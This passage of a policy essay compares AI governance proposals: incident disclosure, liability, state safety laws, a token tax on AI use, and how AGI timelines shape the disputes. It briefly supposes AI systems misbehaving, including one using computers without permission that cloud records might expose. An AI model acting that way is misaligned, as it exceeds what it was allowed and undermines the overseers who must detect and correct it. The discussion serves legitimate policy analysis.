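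Incident reports also help both engineers, who need to know about misbehavior to fix it, and voters, who must decide how far to trust the companies. Amodei would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Lifland supports these requirements, although he disagrees with Amodei about much else. Reporting incidents only to a regulator would help engineers fix misbehavior but do less to limit anyone's power.

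Lawsuits also give outsiders some leverage over companies whose agents harm them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but its owners' expected loss is at most $10 billion. Another reason is that nobody could sue after human extinction, or after a coup that replaced the judges.

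Amodei and Mowshowitz also want states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress does. State laws could cover dangers that Congress overlooks. Leaving states this freedom would also keep some authority over AI outside the national government, much as Myerson wants local institutions to hold some political authority in general.

### Taxing the use of AI

A tax on AI is mainly a remedy for lost public revenue. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually bill their customers. At a 10% rate, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so a country without data centers could collect it too.

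Companies could cheat by misreporting how many tokens they sold, so Irwin and colleagues would have cloud-computing providers check the numbers. A provider would first try to verify the count from the outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use for that kind of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the model from the inside. Irwin and colleagues leave open how to tax people who run AI on their own machines.

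They would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, and presumably so would the AI that replaces a company's accountants. This exemption makes the tax much less effective at protecting jobs. A common argument for taxing robots is that governments tax human work more heavily than the machines that replace it, and exempting business use leaves that difference in place.

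A token tax would also raise modest revenue. By the formula Irwin and colleagues cite, if the labor share dropped from 60% to 10%, the most a government could raise from taxing work would fall by about 28.4% of GDP. If households spent a tenth of GDP on AI, a 10% token tax would raise only 1% of GDP. A tax on all consumption could raise far more. If consumption were 70% of GDP and did not shrink in response, a rate of about 41% would replace the full 28.4%.

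None of this would restore citizens' leverage. Suppose the government pays a family without work $1,000 a month and the family spends $100 of it on AI. The token tax returns $10 of the government's own money. New money has to come from people with other income, mostly the owners of capital, so the government would depend on them. Myerson's idea of spending such revenue on education is better in this respect, because a later government can stop the payments but can't take back what people have learned, though their skills give them leverage only while somebody needs those skills.

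A token tax would do almost nothing about misalignment. It applies when a company sells AI, so a company that kept its best model in-house to build the next one would owe nothing on that work. The cloud providers' records might help investigators notice an AI system using computers without permission, but they could also give a few companies, and any government that obtained them, a detailed picture of how everyone else uses AI.

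### Which danger, and how soon

Many of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on when AGI will arrive. Whether the date is 2028 or 2045, people who think misaligned AI is the greater danger will accept fewer developers and more secrecy, while people who fear the developers more will not. They would also still disagree about whether AI should always obey its owner, who should audit it, and whether paying people an income solves the problem or only makes it easier to live with.

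Amodei and Lifland, by contrast, worry about much the same danger but disagree about a pause. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than America's lead over China allows, so he puts an international agreement first. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take and whether a deal with China is possible.

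Acemoglu's policies depend on timing more than he acknowledges. He expects AI to replace few workers completely within ten years, which leaves time for public debate, new institutions and AI designed around workers. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, most of those reforms will come too late. Gans prefers learning from mistakes, which depends less on the date than on whether people can still undo them.

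Expected timing also affects measures that nearly everyone supports. Training independent auditors, passing a disclosure law and setting up a tax could easily take five years. People who expect AGI sooner will have to rely mostly on evaluators already working inside the companies, with whatever access the companies allow.
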